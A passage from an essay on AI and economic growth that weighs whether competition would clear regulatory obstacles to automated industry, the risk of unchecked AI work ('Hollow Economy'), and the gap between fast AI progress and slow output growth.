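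Even with willing investors, a new factory or mine needs land that someone already owns, and neighbours may object to the project. Courts and planning authorities can delay construction that robots could finish in months.

### Would competition remove the obstacles?

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that only one country would need to waive its permits. A country whose industry grew by 32 percent a year would soon outgrow its rivals, which would have to follow or fall behind. On the figures in their example, a country that started with 5 percent of the world's industry and grew at that rate would have more than half after about 11 years if the rest grew by 2 percent a year. They add that authoritarian states may have an advantage, because they can force a higher rate of saving and ignore environmental rules.

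Past rivalries partly support this argument. In wartime the American government sped up penicillin production, and Germany suspended its grain duties. But Germany had kept those duties through 35 years of peacetime rivalry with Britain, which had none. However, the duties cost Germany little overall, and governments would have far more reason to act if a rival's industry were doubling every few years.

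A country also can't waive other countries' rules. If its factories depend on imported chips or minerals, suppliers can refuse to sell them. Rivals may instead agree to limit the race, although each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

Competition could lead firms to drop safeguards that are still needed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI quickly makes work cheaper to do, but that checking the work still takes scarce human time. A firm can gain by selling unchecked work if others bear most of the damage when it fails. They warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises but much of it has little use. They propose making firms liable for the harm and expect insurers to charge for covering it.

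AI could do some of the checking, which works well for code and mathematics because a computer can often test the answer. In other fields, Catalini and colleagues warn, the AI that checks the work may miss the same errors as the AI that did it. Firms that automate junior jobs also train fewer of the experts who will have to check AI's work later.

Competition does even less to spread the gains. In the factory example, owners use three-quarters of their factories to build more factories, which leaves a quarter to make goods for everyone else. At 32 percent annual growth, that quarter takes about five years to make as much as all the factories could have made at the start. A country trying to outgrow a rival has a reason to keep investing rather than let its people consume more. It may also use the new factories to make weapons.

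### Fast progress in AI and fast growth in output

"Takeoff speed" can mean how quickly AI improves or how quickly it changes the economy. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow far faster than it ever has.

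AI's abilities have improved quickly without a takeoff of this kind. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and finds the longest ones that AI can complete in about half of its attempts. According to Chan and colleagues, this length has doubled about every three months since 2024. Quartz (2026) reports that American output per hour grew by 2.1 percent a year between the end of 2019 and early 2026, the same as its average since 1947. At that rate it doubles every 33 years. Output has lately grown faster than hours worked, and Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI as one possible reason.

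Faster research would not necessarily close this gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid advances in computing and mathematics could make up for slow ones in medicine. That may be true of technology, but output depends more on the slowest fields, because better software does little to make up for slow medical trials.

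Even in an industrial explosion, GDP might grow more slowly than the number of factories. Farming became far more productive in the twentieth century, yet it now produces less than 1 percent of American GDP, because people didn't eat much more as food became cheaper. Robot-made goods could shrink as a share of GDP for the same reason.

The time between the two kinds of takeoff could be long. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI research becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half. Suppose automated factories then make up 1 percent of the economy and grow by 32 percent a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. If prices stay the same, annual growth in total output is 5.6 percent after ten years and reaches 15 percent only after about 17 years. Growth could speed up sooner if AI took over most office work, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, or if robots spread faster than in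 this example.
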